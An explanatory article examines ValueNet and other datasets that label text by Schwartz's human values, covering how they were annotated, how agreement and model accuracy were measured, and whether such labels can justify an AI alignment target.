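# ValueNet and other datasets of human values in text: what they record and whether AI should be aligned to them

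## Basic human values and the practice of labelling them in text

A value dataset is a collection of texts that people have labelled according to the human values at stake in them. A label might link a sentence to security or to kindness towards friends, and record whether the event in the sentence helps or harms that value. Researchers use these datasets to train language models to recognise values in new text. One of the larger examples, ValueNet (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), contains 21,374 short English scenarios that crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) judged against ten basic values.

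These datasets are of interest for aligning AI as well as for classifying text. Developers of an AI system that advises people or acts for them must choose an alignment target, which is what they train or instruct the system to conform to. The judgements of many ordinary people may seem a fairer target than the developers' own. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) pose this problem in the title of their paper, *What Values should an Agent Align with?* Whether labelled text can help answer that question depends on what the labels are. ValueNet and several later datasets take their list of values from psychology.

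### Schwartz's theory

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats basic values as desirable goals that guide people across situations and differ in importance from person to person. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), he distinguishes them from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Someone who values honesty, for example, values it at work, in sport and among friends. People also use values as standards, judging an action or policy partly by whether it helps or hinders the goals they care about.

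Schwartz derived ten basic human values from three requirements of human life: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with others and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, because people who never restrain their impulses are hard to deal with and make groups unstable. The ten values fall into four higher-order categories.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal |
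|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Shared by openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
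| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

The order of the rows matters because the values form a circle, with the last row next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, achievement sits beside power because people who seek personal success often gain authority over others. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Seeking personal success can get in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. Most actions involve several values. Going to church, in Schwartz's example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while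 working against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes depends on this trade-off, and so on their value priorities, meaning how much each value matters to them relative to the others.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few values as they find useful, so the theory does not require ten. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19. For example, they split universalism into three values (tolerance of those who differ, concern for equality and justice, and protection of nature) and made humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image, separate values.

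Schwartz reports evidence for the circle from 210 samples in 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, though most of the samples consisted of students or schoolteachers. To check that the list left nothing out, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought important in their own culture, and these correlated with the existing values as he had expected. The finer division into 19 values has also held up fairly well. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, recovered all 19 among 9,590 people in China.

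Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) write in *ValuesML* that the set of values is near-universal, but that people differ in how much importance they give each one. They add that people associate the same value with different behaviour. For example, people in Brazil who want to protect the environment may think first of saving water, while those in the United Kingdom may think first of recycling. Anyone who labels a sentence about recycling brings such associations to the task.

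### How questionnaires measure priorities

In Schwartz's first survey, people rated 57 abstract terms, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives. Respondents with little schooling found this hard. His later Portrait Values Questionnaire uses short descriptions of people instead. One describes a woman who likes to think up new ideas and do things in her own original way. The respondent answers "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The researcher infers the respondent's values from these answers, without naming values as the subject.

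The European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across Europe, uses a version with 21 portraits. A scoring guide from GESIS, a German social-science institute, assigns two portraits to each value except universalism, which gets three. Nine in ten respondents finish in two to five minutes, but so few items can measure each value only roughly. Schwartz gives an average reliability of 0.57 for the ten values on this version, compared with 0.77 on the revised 57-item questionnaire. A reliability of 1 would mean that the items for a value were perfectly consistent with each other.

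Raw scores need correcting because some people rate nearly everything as important and others hardly anything. Centring does this by subtracting each person's mean score from their score on each value. Suppose two respondents both score 5 out of 6 on security, but the first averages 5.2 over all the portraits and the second 3.4. Their centred scores are -0.2 and +1.6, which puts security slightly below the first person's average and far above the second's. Schwartz calls this kind of correction critical because, he argues, trade-offs between values influence what people do, not the values' absolute ratings.

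However, centring discards information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who rates every value low may care little for values as guides, while a person who rates many of them high may live by them more. Centring also changes findings. In a meta-analysis they discuss, the personality trait of agreeableness correlates with power values at -0.57 in centred ratings and at -0.25 in raw ones. With either method, the researcher has the same person's answers about all ten values, which a label on one scenario for one value does not provide.

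### How a labelled dataset comes about

Psychologists use questionnaires to learn about the respondent, whereas researchers who set up annotation tasks usually want to learn about the text and treat the person labelling it, the annotator, as the measuring instrument. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about annotation for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, which divides the work into four stages: designing the task, managing annotators and collecting their answers, assessing quality, and improving the data and settling the final labels.

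In the design stage of a value dataset, researchers choose scenarios, a list of values and a question. Annotators might be asked whether "giving up my seat to a stranger on the bus" serves benevolence, with yes, no and unrelated as the possible answers. Small decisions also matter, such as whether to show annotators a sentence or a whole paragraph, and how long the instructions can be before people stop reading them.

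The team then recruits annotators. Many teams hire crowdworkers and screen them with test questions, as Qiu and colleagues did. Scharfbillig and colleagues instead had 66 annotators with research experience in values label 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, while 21 curators reviewed the labels and resolved disagreements. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an estimate that experts agree with one another only modestly more than non-experts do.

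Several people usually label each text. ValueNet had four annotators per scenario. In *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 1,079 people label 5,211 social media posts, with a median of six people per post. Most teams then combine the answers into one label, for example by majority vote or by taking the mean. Harvey and colleagues found that this step troubled practitioners. Three of the ten they interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for the next task.

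That task is often training a model. The model receives a scenario and the name of a value and returns a number, which in ValueNet ranges from -1 (harms the value) to +1 (serves it). Training adjusts the model to bring its output closer to the final label, without using the individual answers. The trained model can then score text that no person has labelled. Qiu and colleagues used their model's scores as a reward, a signal that a chatbot learns to raise during training, so the crowdworkers' answers indirectly influenced what the chatbot says.

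### Fleiss' kappa

Before settling on final labels, teams usually measure how much the annotators agree. A plain percentage overstates their agreement, since people answering at random would sometimes agree too. The kappa statistic corrects for chance, but it originally worked only for a fixed pair of raters. Fleiss (1971), in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended it to more than two raters and allowed different people to rate different items, which suits crowdwork.

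Let *n* people label each item. For item *i*, let nᵢⱼ be the number who chose category *j*. The agreement on that item is the share of all pairs of annotators who gave the same answer:

Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Write P for the average of Pᵢ over all items. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each category in the whole dataset. Kappa is then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Take four invented scenarios with four annotators each:

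| Scenario | Yes | No | Unrelated | Pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.000 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.167 |

The average agreement P is 0.667. Of the 16 answers, 8 are yes, 5 no and 3 unrelated, so Pₑ = 0.500² + 0.3125² + 0.1875² = 0.383. Kappa is (0.667 − 0.383) / (1 − 0.383), or 0.46. Qiu and colleagues report 0.48 for ValueNet's annotators. Such values are "moderate" by a popular rule of thumb, but its cut-offs are based on opinion, and kappa tends to be higher when annotators have fewer categories.

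Dropping scenario D, on which no three annotators agreed, raises kappa to 0.69 for the remaining three scenarios, although no annotator has changed an answer. ValueNet applied the same filter, keeping only scenarios on which at least three of the four annotators agreed.

Kappa also treats a disagreement between "yes" and "no" as equally serious as one between "yes" and "unrelated". Weighted coefficients can give the two different weights. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think these coefficients may suit many text tasks better, but concede that their scores are even harder to interpret. No coefficient of agreement shows that a label is valid, meaning that it captures the concept it stands for. As Harvey and colleagues stress, annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

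### The argument from labels to a target

Suppose a developer takes the final labels of a value dataset, or a model trained on them, as an alignment target. The reasoning that would justify this has five premises:

1. The labels record people's values.
2. Dataset makers can remove differences between annotators without losing anything that matters.
3. The annotators can stand for the people who count.
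4. Someone can combine many judgements without making an arbitrary choice.
5. What people on the whole judge right is what an AI should follow.

In the ValueNet paper, Qiu and colleagues state a version of the first premise. They assume that values underlie attitudes, so that people judge an event positively if it promotes goals they value. Schwartz agrees that values shape attitudes but calls it "hazardous to infer basic value priorities" from opinions on specific matters, because several values may lie behind one opinion. He cites a survey measure that sorted people into materialists and post-materialists by their goals for their country. When researchers replaced the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was the main worry at the time.

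The second premise depends on why annotators differ. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several reasons: annotators may fail to follow the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the text may contain too little information, the answer may depend on the annotator's own beliefs, or the annotators may be the wrong people for the task. Only some of these are mistakes by the annotator. Epstein and colleagues criticise earlier work on detecting Schwartz values, including ValueNet, for assuming that every case has one correct label. They favour perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators can be information worth keeping.

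The third premise moves from measurement to the question of whose judgements should count when someone chooses a system's values. A dataset could record its annotators' views accurately and still leave out the views of most people the system will affect. The fourth premise matters because aggregation rules can give different results. Majority vote gives scenario B above a score of +1, while the mean gives +0.75. The mean also gives the same score, 0, to an even split between "yes" and "no" and to a unanimous "unrelated".

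The fifth premise moves from descriptive claims about what people think is right to a normative claim about what a system ought to do. Better sampling or higher agreement would improve the description but would not justify that move.

Few authors assert all five. Qiu and colleagues mainly want a chatbot that can estimate what a user cares about and keep to an assigned persona, which requires much less. Liscio and colleagues hold that an agent's behaviour must accord with human values, but they doubt that general lists such as Schwartz's are specific enough for concrete decisions and propose a separate list for each context. But a developer who uses combined labels as the target relies on all five, including those that no one involved has defended.

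## How ValueNet was built and what its labels say

The first premise, that the labels record people's values, depends on which texts ValueNet's makers chose and what they asked workers about them. Qiu and colleagues, from the University of California, Los Angeles and Microsoft Research, took their texts from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday situations and rules of thumb about them that another group released in 2020. One entry is the sentence "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game." Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) report in *VALUEFLOW* that it is labelled positive for achievement.

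### Finding scenarios by keyword

Qiu and colleagues searched for keywords to find texts related to Schwartz's ten values. For each value, they started with the words in Schwartz's definition, such as "ambitious", "successful" and "capable" for achievement. They added words that Datamuse, an online word-finding service, listed as similar in meaning or strongly associated. They also took words from GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. People then checked the lists. The search reduced words to their base forms, so that "succeeds" and "succeeded" would both match.

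Myles's sentence contains none of the words in Schwartz's definition of achievement. The search probably found it through "impress", a word from one of the two wider sets.

The keyword search limits what the dataset can contain. Sitting up all night with a sick neighbour serves benevolence, but the search finds a sentence about it only if one of its words is on the list. The search also determines what "unrelated" means in ValueNet. The scenarios that workers labelled unrelated are mostly false hits, sentences that contain a keyword although the value is not at stake, rather than a sample of ordinary text. Judging by the published results, only about a third of the test entries are unrelated, a much smaller share than in ordinary writing. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained models on ValueNet and applied them to Reddit, and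 they considered a randomly chosen post unlikely to express any Schwartz value.

### The question and the workers

The team hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each assignment concerned one value, whose definition stayed on the screen throughout. Workers first saw three examples, whose correct answers were "yes", "no" and "unrelated", and then had to get a test question right before starting the ten-question main survey.

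For each scenario, the worker answered "yes" if they thought it would promote the value and "no" if they thought it would hinder it. In Myles's case, the worker had to decide whether wanting to impress one's parents at baseball serves achievement, which the task defined as personal success through showing competence by social standards. The scenario leaves out how well Myles played. A worker could answer "yes" because Myles seems to care about achievement or because trying to impress people tends to lead to success, and both reasons would produce the same label. Nobody asked workers whether Myles was right to want this or how much they personally cared about achievement.

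Two of the ten questions were hidden checks. Two PhD students separately labelled a small set of scenarios, and the team used the 100 on which they agreed for these checks. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed the qualification test. Such a test screens out people who click at random, but also careful people who understand a value differently from the two students. Qiu and colleagues ran the selection on the values with the most scenarios, so some workers may have qualified on one value and then labelled another.

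Four workers judged each scenario. For the 21,374 entries in the final dataset that makes 85,496 answers, or about 193 for each qualified worker.

### From four answers to one number

Qiu and colleagues report that the workers agreed 64.9% of the time, which fits the kappa of 0.48. If two people each used three answers about equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, and correcting 64.9% for that gives 0.47.

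To keep to "commonly-agreed attitudes", the team later dropped every scenario on which fewer than three workers agreed. Both figures include the dropped scenarios, so agreement on the released entries must be higher. It is unclear how many scenarios the team dropped, because the paper gives 21,374 as both the number drawn from Social Chemistry 101 and the size of the finished dataset.

The positive label on Myles's sentence means at least three of the four workers answered "yes". The fourth may have agreed, or may have thought the sentence was about pleasing one's parents and unrelated to achievement.

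Finally, the team scored each "yes" as +1, "no" as -1 and "unrelated" as 0. They call this score the scenario's utility, a term from economics for the satisfaction that guides people's choices. They explain that an action with a higher utility for some value is more desirable to people who appreciate that value. A +1 therefore does not mean that the event is good. For example, boasting about a promotion to a colleague who has just lost a job might score +1 for achievement and -1 for benevolence. Which matters more depends on a person's value priorities, which ValueNet does not contain.

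*From Values to Opinions* (2023) trained a language model to answer like a person with given priorities among ten values, then used ValueNet's scenarios to test whether it could predict that person's behaviour. The improvement over a model given a long prompt instead of this training was statistically significant for only two of the values, achievement and self-direction.

The single number also combines two judgements, whether the value is at stake and whether the event helps or harms it. Later researchers have separated them. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023), van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues merged +1 and -1 into one class, "relevant", and treated 0 as "not relevant". Borenstein and colleagues did the same for one model and trained a second on only the +1 and -1 entries to predict whether the event helps or harms the value. They needed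 both because a model that only detects the topic could not distinguish a community that constantly attacks tradition from one that constantly defends it.

### Fewer texts than entries

ValueNet has about 21,000 entries, but Kim and colleagues count only about 17,000 different texts in it. This is probably because some sentences contained keywords for more than one value and were shown to workers more than once, each time with a different definition.

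On average, each text has about 1.25 labels out of a possible ten. The entry for Myles links him only to achievement, although Schwartz's description of conformity includes honouring one's parents and his description of power includes social recognition. No worker considered those values unless the search also filed the sentence under them. Schwartz holds that people act on trade-offs between values, but for most texts ValueNet records only one side of any trade-off.

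### A model with ten outputs

Qiu and colleagues used the labels to train a model that fills in the missing values. For a scenario *s* it returns ten numbers, one for each value:

V(s) = [V_security(s), V_power(s), V_achievement(s), ..., V_tradition(s)]

The model predicts these numbers, each between -1 and +1, one value at a time. For Myles, a well-trained model should predict a number close to +1 for achievement. It extrapolates the other nine numbers from how workers labeled other sentences.

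The team trained the model on 16,030 entries and kept 3,206 for validation and 2,138 for the final test. They built several versions on language models that were standard at the time, such as BERT. Most versions were trained to minimise the squared difference between their output and the label. If a sentence has probability *p* of being labelled +1 ("yes") and probability *q* of being labelled -1 ("no"), the output with the smallest expected squared error is *p* − *q*. This is 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but 0 also stands for "unrelated", so a user who sees a 0 cannot tell the two cases apart.

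To score the models, the team rounded their outputs to -1, 0 or +1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of items a model put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of items in a class that the model found). The results on the original 2021 dataset were as follows.

| Model | F1, negative | F1, unrelated | F1, positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
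| BERT | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| BART | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

BERT beat fastText, a simple classifier that largely ignores word order, by only three percentage points. The precision and recall figures imply that about half of the test items are negative, a third unrelated and the rest positive, so a program that always answered "negative" would have scored about 0.5. BERT found only 39% of the positive items. Its accuracy also varied greatly by value, from 0.82 for conformity to 0.35 for power, which is about the same as guessing randomly among the three labels.

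The figures for BART in the table cannot all be right. It has the highest accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to training it as a classifier with three separate classes, but its F1 on negative items is 0.00. If half of the test items are negative and BART got them all wrong, its accuracy could not exceed about 0.5. A plausible explanation is that the labels were shifted. Programs usually number three classes 0, 1 and 2. If nobody converted these back to -1, 0 and +1 before scoring, BART's results for negative items would appear in the column for unrelated ones, and its results for unrelated items in the column for positive ones. Its F1 scores would then be 0.76 on negative and 0.54 on unrelated items, close to BERT's 0.73 and 0.50. The same pattern appears in the results for the other two versions of the dataset.

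Later models did somewhat better. Van der Meer and colleagues tested the original ValueNet model on the simpler question of whether a value is relevant. It had an average F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.40 for always answering yes. Their own BERT model, trained on the same data, reached 0.66. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to judge all ten values in a single prompt, without training them on ValueNet. DeepSeek-V3 reached an accuracy of 0.64 on the three-way question, although BERT did best on three of the ten values.

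Newer models may well score higher, but the score alone cannot show whether the model or the label is wrong when they differ. Chen and colleagues describe a case from another dataset in which annotators had linked tradition to an argument that homeschooling should be banned because it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The model did not make that link, and Chen and colleagues call its answer plausible.

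Models seem to match ValueNet's labels more often on whether a text supports or opposes a value than on whether the value is relevant. Kim and colleagues had several language models score texts from -10 to +10 and compared the signs of the scores with the labels. The signs matched 82.5% of the time when the models rated texts one by one and 86.8% when they ranked texts against each other. Fewer than half of the items that BERT classified as unrelated had that label, so much of the difficulty apparently lies in deciding whether a value is relevant.

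### The balanced and augmented versions

Some values and labels are much more common in ValueNet than others, so Qiu and colleagues released two more versions. In one, the balanced version, they removed some of the negative and unrelated entries for benevolence, the largest of the ten groups. BERT's accuracy on benevolence fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and its overall accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.57.

The augmented version adds scenarios on which workers agreed less and labels them "unrelated". It therefore records disagreement about a value as irrelevance to it. Suppose two workers said that Myles's wish serves achievement and two said that it harms achievement. The original dataset would leave the sentence out. The augmented one could include it with a 0, the same label as a sentence that all its workers thought had nothing to do with achievement, even though none of the four called Myles's wish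 unrelated.

Models trained on this version predicted "unrelated" more often. BERT's recall rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on unrelated items but fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on positive items and from 0.74 to 0.58 on negative ones.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) have since used the augmented version as a benchmark in *EAVIT*. They report a test accuracy of 0.61 for BERT and 0.72 to 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the prompt. Their own system, in which a small model narrows down the candidate values before GPT-4o-mini decides, reached 0.78 with about a third as much text in the prompt. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek-V3's 0.64, because the datasets differ and Zhu and colleagues define the task as a choice between relevant and irrelevant. Their benchmark also marks a model wrong if it correctly labels a contested scenario as relevant to the value.

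### Keeping a chatbot in character

Qiu and colleagues built ValueNet to improve chatbots. Their main experiment used PERSONA-CHAT, a set of about 10,900 conversations in which each speaker plays a persona. Each persona is described in at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". The set also includes revised personas, which reword the originals or make them more general or more specific. A chatbot receives a persona and the conversation so far, and must produce the next line.

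The team first trained two language models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, to imitate the human lines. They then alternated this with reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. The reward used the value model as follows:

1. Compute the ten numbers V for each persona sentence and for each line that the chatbot produces.
2. Match each line *t* with the persona sentence whose numbers are most similar to its own, and call the similarity rₜ. It lies between -1 and +1.
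3. For each line, let γ be one plus the number of lines matched with the same persona sentence.
4. Add up the scores of all lines and divide by the number of persona sentences, N:

R = (1/N) Σₜ sign(rₜ) · |rₜ|^(sign(rₜ) · γ)

The exponent γ discourages repetition. Suppose a persona likes adventure and has a dog, and the chatbot produces two lines, each with a similarity of 0.8 to its best match. If one line matches the adventure and the other matches the dog, γ is 2 and each line adds 0.8² = 0.64. If both lines are about skiing and match the adventure, γ is 3 and each adds only 0.8³ = 0.51.

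The printed formula penalizes slightly negative similarities far more than strongly negative ones. With γ = 2, a line with a similarity of -0.1 adds -100, while one with a similarity of -0.9 adds about -1.2. This may seldom have mattered, because rₜ is the best of at least five matches and will rarely be negative.

The team measured success in three ways. Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the real next line above the alternatives. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the real line, so lower is better. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's line and the real one. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from imitation alone and the second from training with the value reward.

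| Model | Personas | Hits@1 (%) | Perplexity | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Original | 14.51 → 16.44 | 17.23 → 16.83 | 18.74 → 18.76 |
| GPT-2 | Revised | 10.31 → 12.19 | 20.64 → 19.98 | 18.29 → 17.88 |
| DialoGPT | Original | 20.20 → 20.97 | 14.38 → 13.84 | 20.16 → 20.22 |
| DialoGPT | Revised | 15.80 → 18.83 | 17.35 → 17.01 | 19.08 → 19.79 |

The value reward brought a significant improvement in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although Qiu and colleagues write that it did so on every measure. The exception was GPT-2 on revised personas, where F1 fell by 0.41 points, about eight times the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.05). On the original personas, the gains in F1 were tiny.

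They also report that DialoGPT with the value reward set new records for perplexity and F1. The previous best system, P² Bot, had a perplexity of 15.12 on the original personas. DialoGPT reached 14.38 without the reward and 13.84 with it, so more than half of the improvement over P² Bot came from the choice of language model. The team did not report a run with a different reward, such as similarity in wording between line and persona, so it is hard to know how much of the gain depended on values in particular.

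The chatbot gets a higher reward for lines that match its persona, whatever that persona's values are. If it plays somewho enjoys controlling others, it gets a higher reward for sounding controlling. For this purpose, the labels only need to help a model identify which values a sentence expresses. The team did not use them to decide which values a chatbot should have, so even a perfect result on PERSONA-CHAT would not have shown that the labels are suitable for that.

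### Emotions and speaker profiles

A second set of experiments used EMPATHETICDIALOGUES, about 25,000 conversations in which one speaker describes an emotional situation. The first task was to recognise which of 32 emotions the speaker felt. When Qiu and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the ten value numbers as extra input, its accuracy rose from 42.93% to 45.67%. The accuracy of a smaller model, DistilBERT, rose from 41.81% to 43.98%. The value numbers evidently contained useful information that these classifiers had not extracted from the text alone.

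The team then put the predicted emotion in front of the text, turning "I finally got promoted!" into "proud I finally got promoted!", and had a chatbot reply. With DialoGPT, perplexity fell from 13.48 to 12.32 when the emotion classifier did not use value numbers and to 12.12 when it did, so most of the benefit came from naming the emotion. The value numbers contributed more with GPT-2, where perplexity fell from 14.74 to 14.46 without them and to 14.01 with them.

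Qiu and colleagues also present the ten numbers as a profile of the speaker. For example, they infer from "I miss mom" that the speaker values benevolence, and from "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" that the speaker values power and conformity. These inferences go beyond the labels, which record workers' judgments of whether an event serves a value. A parent may insist on separate beds out of exhaustion or on a doctor's advice. One sentence is also very little evidence about a person's priorities.

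### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Qiu and colleagues admit that their model has trouble telling values apart. It gave "I forgot how to be happy" low scores for every value. They also call the division into ten values an arbitrary convenience, and chose it over Schwartz's division into 19 for simplicity.

Workers saw one sentence at a time, with no information about who was involved or where it happened. In their ethical statement, the researchers say they chose this format because it suits current models and scales easily, but they acknowledge that judgements of some scenarios may vary dramatically between cultures. They describe ValueNet as a model of English-speaking cultures in North America and leave other countries and languages to future research.

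To justify looking for commonly agreed attitudes, the same statement cites surveys in 82 countries that support Schwartz's values. But those surveys concern the list of values, not how people apply it to particular cases. People in two countries can agree that achievement is a value but disagree about whether a boy who wants to impress his parents at baseball is pursuing it.

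## Recognising a value, judging an action and ranking values

A person who reads the phrase "reporting my brother to the police" can judge whether the act has anything to do with security or benevolence, whether it is right, whether most people would think it right, and whether they themselves value security more than benevolence. These judgements need not agree. Someone can see that the report serves security, disapprove of it, and know that most people would approve.

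Researchers describe answers to all of these questions as data on human values. Whether the labels record people's values, as the first premise requires, therefore depends on which question the annotators answered. The main datasets differ a good deal in this, even when they use the same texts.

### Rules for a five-year-old

Qiu and colleagues took ValueNet's scenarios from *Social Chemistry 101*, in which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had asked quite different questions about them. *Social Chemistry 101* contains about 104,000 one-sentence situations. Some 62,000 are titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 30,000 are sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, which is probably where Myles and his baseball game come from. The remaining 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

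Readers of the forum about bad behaviour vote on who was in the wrong. Forbes and colleagues left out these plain moral verdicts and paid crowdworkers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation, explaining the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to name an action and judge it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". It also had to make sense without the situation and be neither too narrow nor too broad. For a situation about not tipping a cashier, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, while a rule that shoppers usually need not tip cashiers was acceptable.

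The workers produced 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each. Rules for the same situation can favour different judgements. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list one rule that it is unacceptable to injure a person and another that it is OK to want revenge.

Addressing a five-year-old probably influences what workers write. Adults explaining manners to a child tend to say what people expect and leave out their own doubts. A worker who privately believes that families should protect their own might still write that people should report crimes.

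Next, a worker splits the rule into its action and its judgement and places the judgement on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions tell workers to transcribe the rule's judgement, not their own. The worker then estimates what portion of people would agree, using five bands that run from about 1% to over 90%, so a contested rule can stay in the dataset and be marked as contested. The example for the middle band, about 50%, is that it is okay to have an abortion.

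Suppose a worker is given the rule "It's wrong to report your brother to the police" but thinks that reporting him is right. She must enter "bad", because the act is wrong under the rule. Forbes and colleagues say that workers can show their disagreement through their estimate of how many people agree. But if she believes that nearly everyone accepts the rule, she has to choose between giving an honest estimate and showing her disagreement. The agreement figure therefore mixes a guess about other people's views with an unknown amount of the worker's own opinion, and the guesses varied somewhat with the workers' backgrounds.

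Each rule has twelve such attributes, including whether the action is legal where the worker lives. The nearest to a personal report is cultural pressure, for which workers say how much pressure they, or people they know, feel about the action. But people can feel pressure to do things they think are wrong. Forbes and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of what people hold to be right, and say that the rules do not prescribe anything. That description fits the dataset well, because it records norms that workers could put into words and guesses about how widely people share them.

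### The values behind an argument

People can also identify which value an argument appeals to even if they reject the argument. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) collected 9,324 arguments, each with a conclusion, a premise and a label for whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. For each argument, three crowdworkers marked which of 54 values it draws on, such as "be just" or "have a safe country". These values fall into 20 categories adapted from Schwartz.

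One argument in the dataset opposes ending economic sanctions on the ground that they provide security and ensure fair treatment of citizens. Its labels are societal security and "universalism: concern", the category that covers equality and justice. An annotator who thinks that sanctions mostly hurt the poor could attach the same two labels, because the task is to identify the values the argument appeals to, not to judge whether it succeeds. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used the dataset and drew 39 teams. The paper explains that arguments appeal to values because people generally accept values as reasons why an option is ethically desirable. Both sides of most debates share that acceptance, so the labels give little indication of who is on which side.

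They are even weaker evidence of the writers' own values. Of the 9,324 arguments, 7,368 come from an earlier IBM collection. Its crowdworkers wrote one argument on each side of a controversial topic, so they need not have believed either. The rest come from an online forum on the future of Europe, an Indian website for debate practice, a Chinese question-and-answer site, *The New York Times* and a medieval collection of Islamic sermons and sayings.

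How often a value appears depends heavily on the source. Annotators linked 15.6% of the arguments from the European forum to protecting the environment, but 3.6% of those from IBM's collection. The IBM writers may have cared just as much about the environment, but they had a list of 71 topics to write about, and few of these seem to have involved it.

The organisers later moved from single arguments to longer texts. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) used about 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words from the ValuesML project, in which Scharfbillig and colleagues had annotators label news articles and party manifestos. For every sentence and each of 19 values, the labels show whether the sentence refers to the value and, if so, whether what it describes helps to attain the value or constrains it. When annotators could not tell which, the columns for "attained" and "constrained" both contain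 0.5. This separates doubt about the direction from irrelevance, whereas ValueNet can give both the same label.

The organisers also scored the two steps separately. The best system reached an F1 of 0.39 at finding the values in a sentence, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary BERT model and 0.06 for random guessing. The best systems reached 0.83, and the BERT model 0.81, at judging whether a sentence attains or constrains a value already known to be there. Newer models may do better than these 2024 results, but the gap suggests that the second step is easier than the first.

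### Labels that models propose and people check

People labelled the datasets described so far. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, to write the labels. Their dataset, ValuePrism, starts from 1.3 million queries that users had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a model that makes moral judgements about situations users describe. They kept 31,000 queries after filtering out unsuitable ones. For each query, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, briefly explained each one, and noted whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either.

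ValuePrism, unlike ValueNet, was built to show both sides of a conflict. In one example, a person lies to protect a friend's feelings, which honesty opposes and the friend's well-being supports. The dataset contains 218,000 such considerations, about seven per situation. Its values and duties are worded freely, so the list is much longer than Schwartz's, with about 4,200 different values and 12,800 different duties.

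Crowdworkers then checked a tenth of the data. All three annotators accepted the value, right or duty as good in 91% of cases, and all three accepted the note of support or opposition in 87%. When Sorensen and colleagues asked them to add anything GPT-4 had missed, they did so only 0.35% of the time. This may be because little was missing, or because finding a gap in a plausible list takes more effort than approving it and paid workers have reason to move on. The annotators confirmed that a consideration was reasonable, but someone who thinks lying is always wrong can still agree that a friend's feelings count in favour of a lie.

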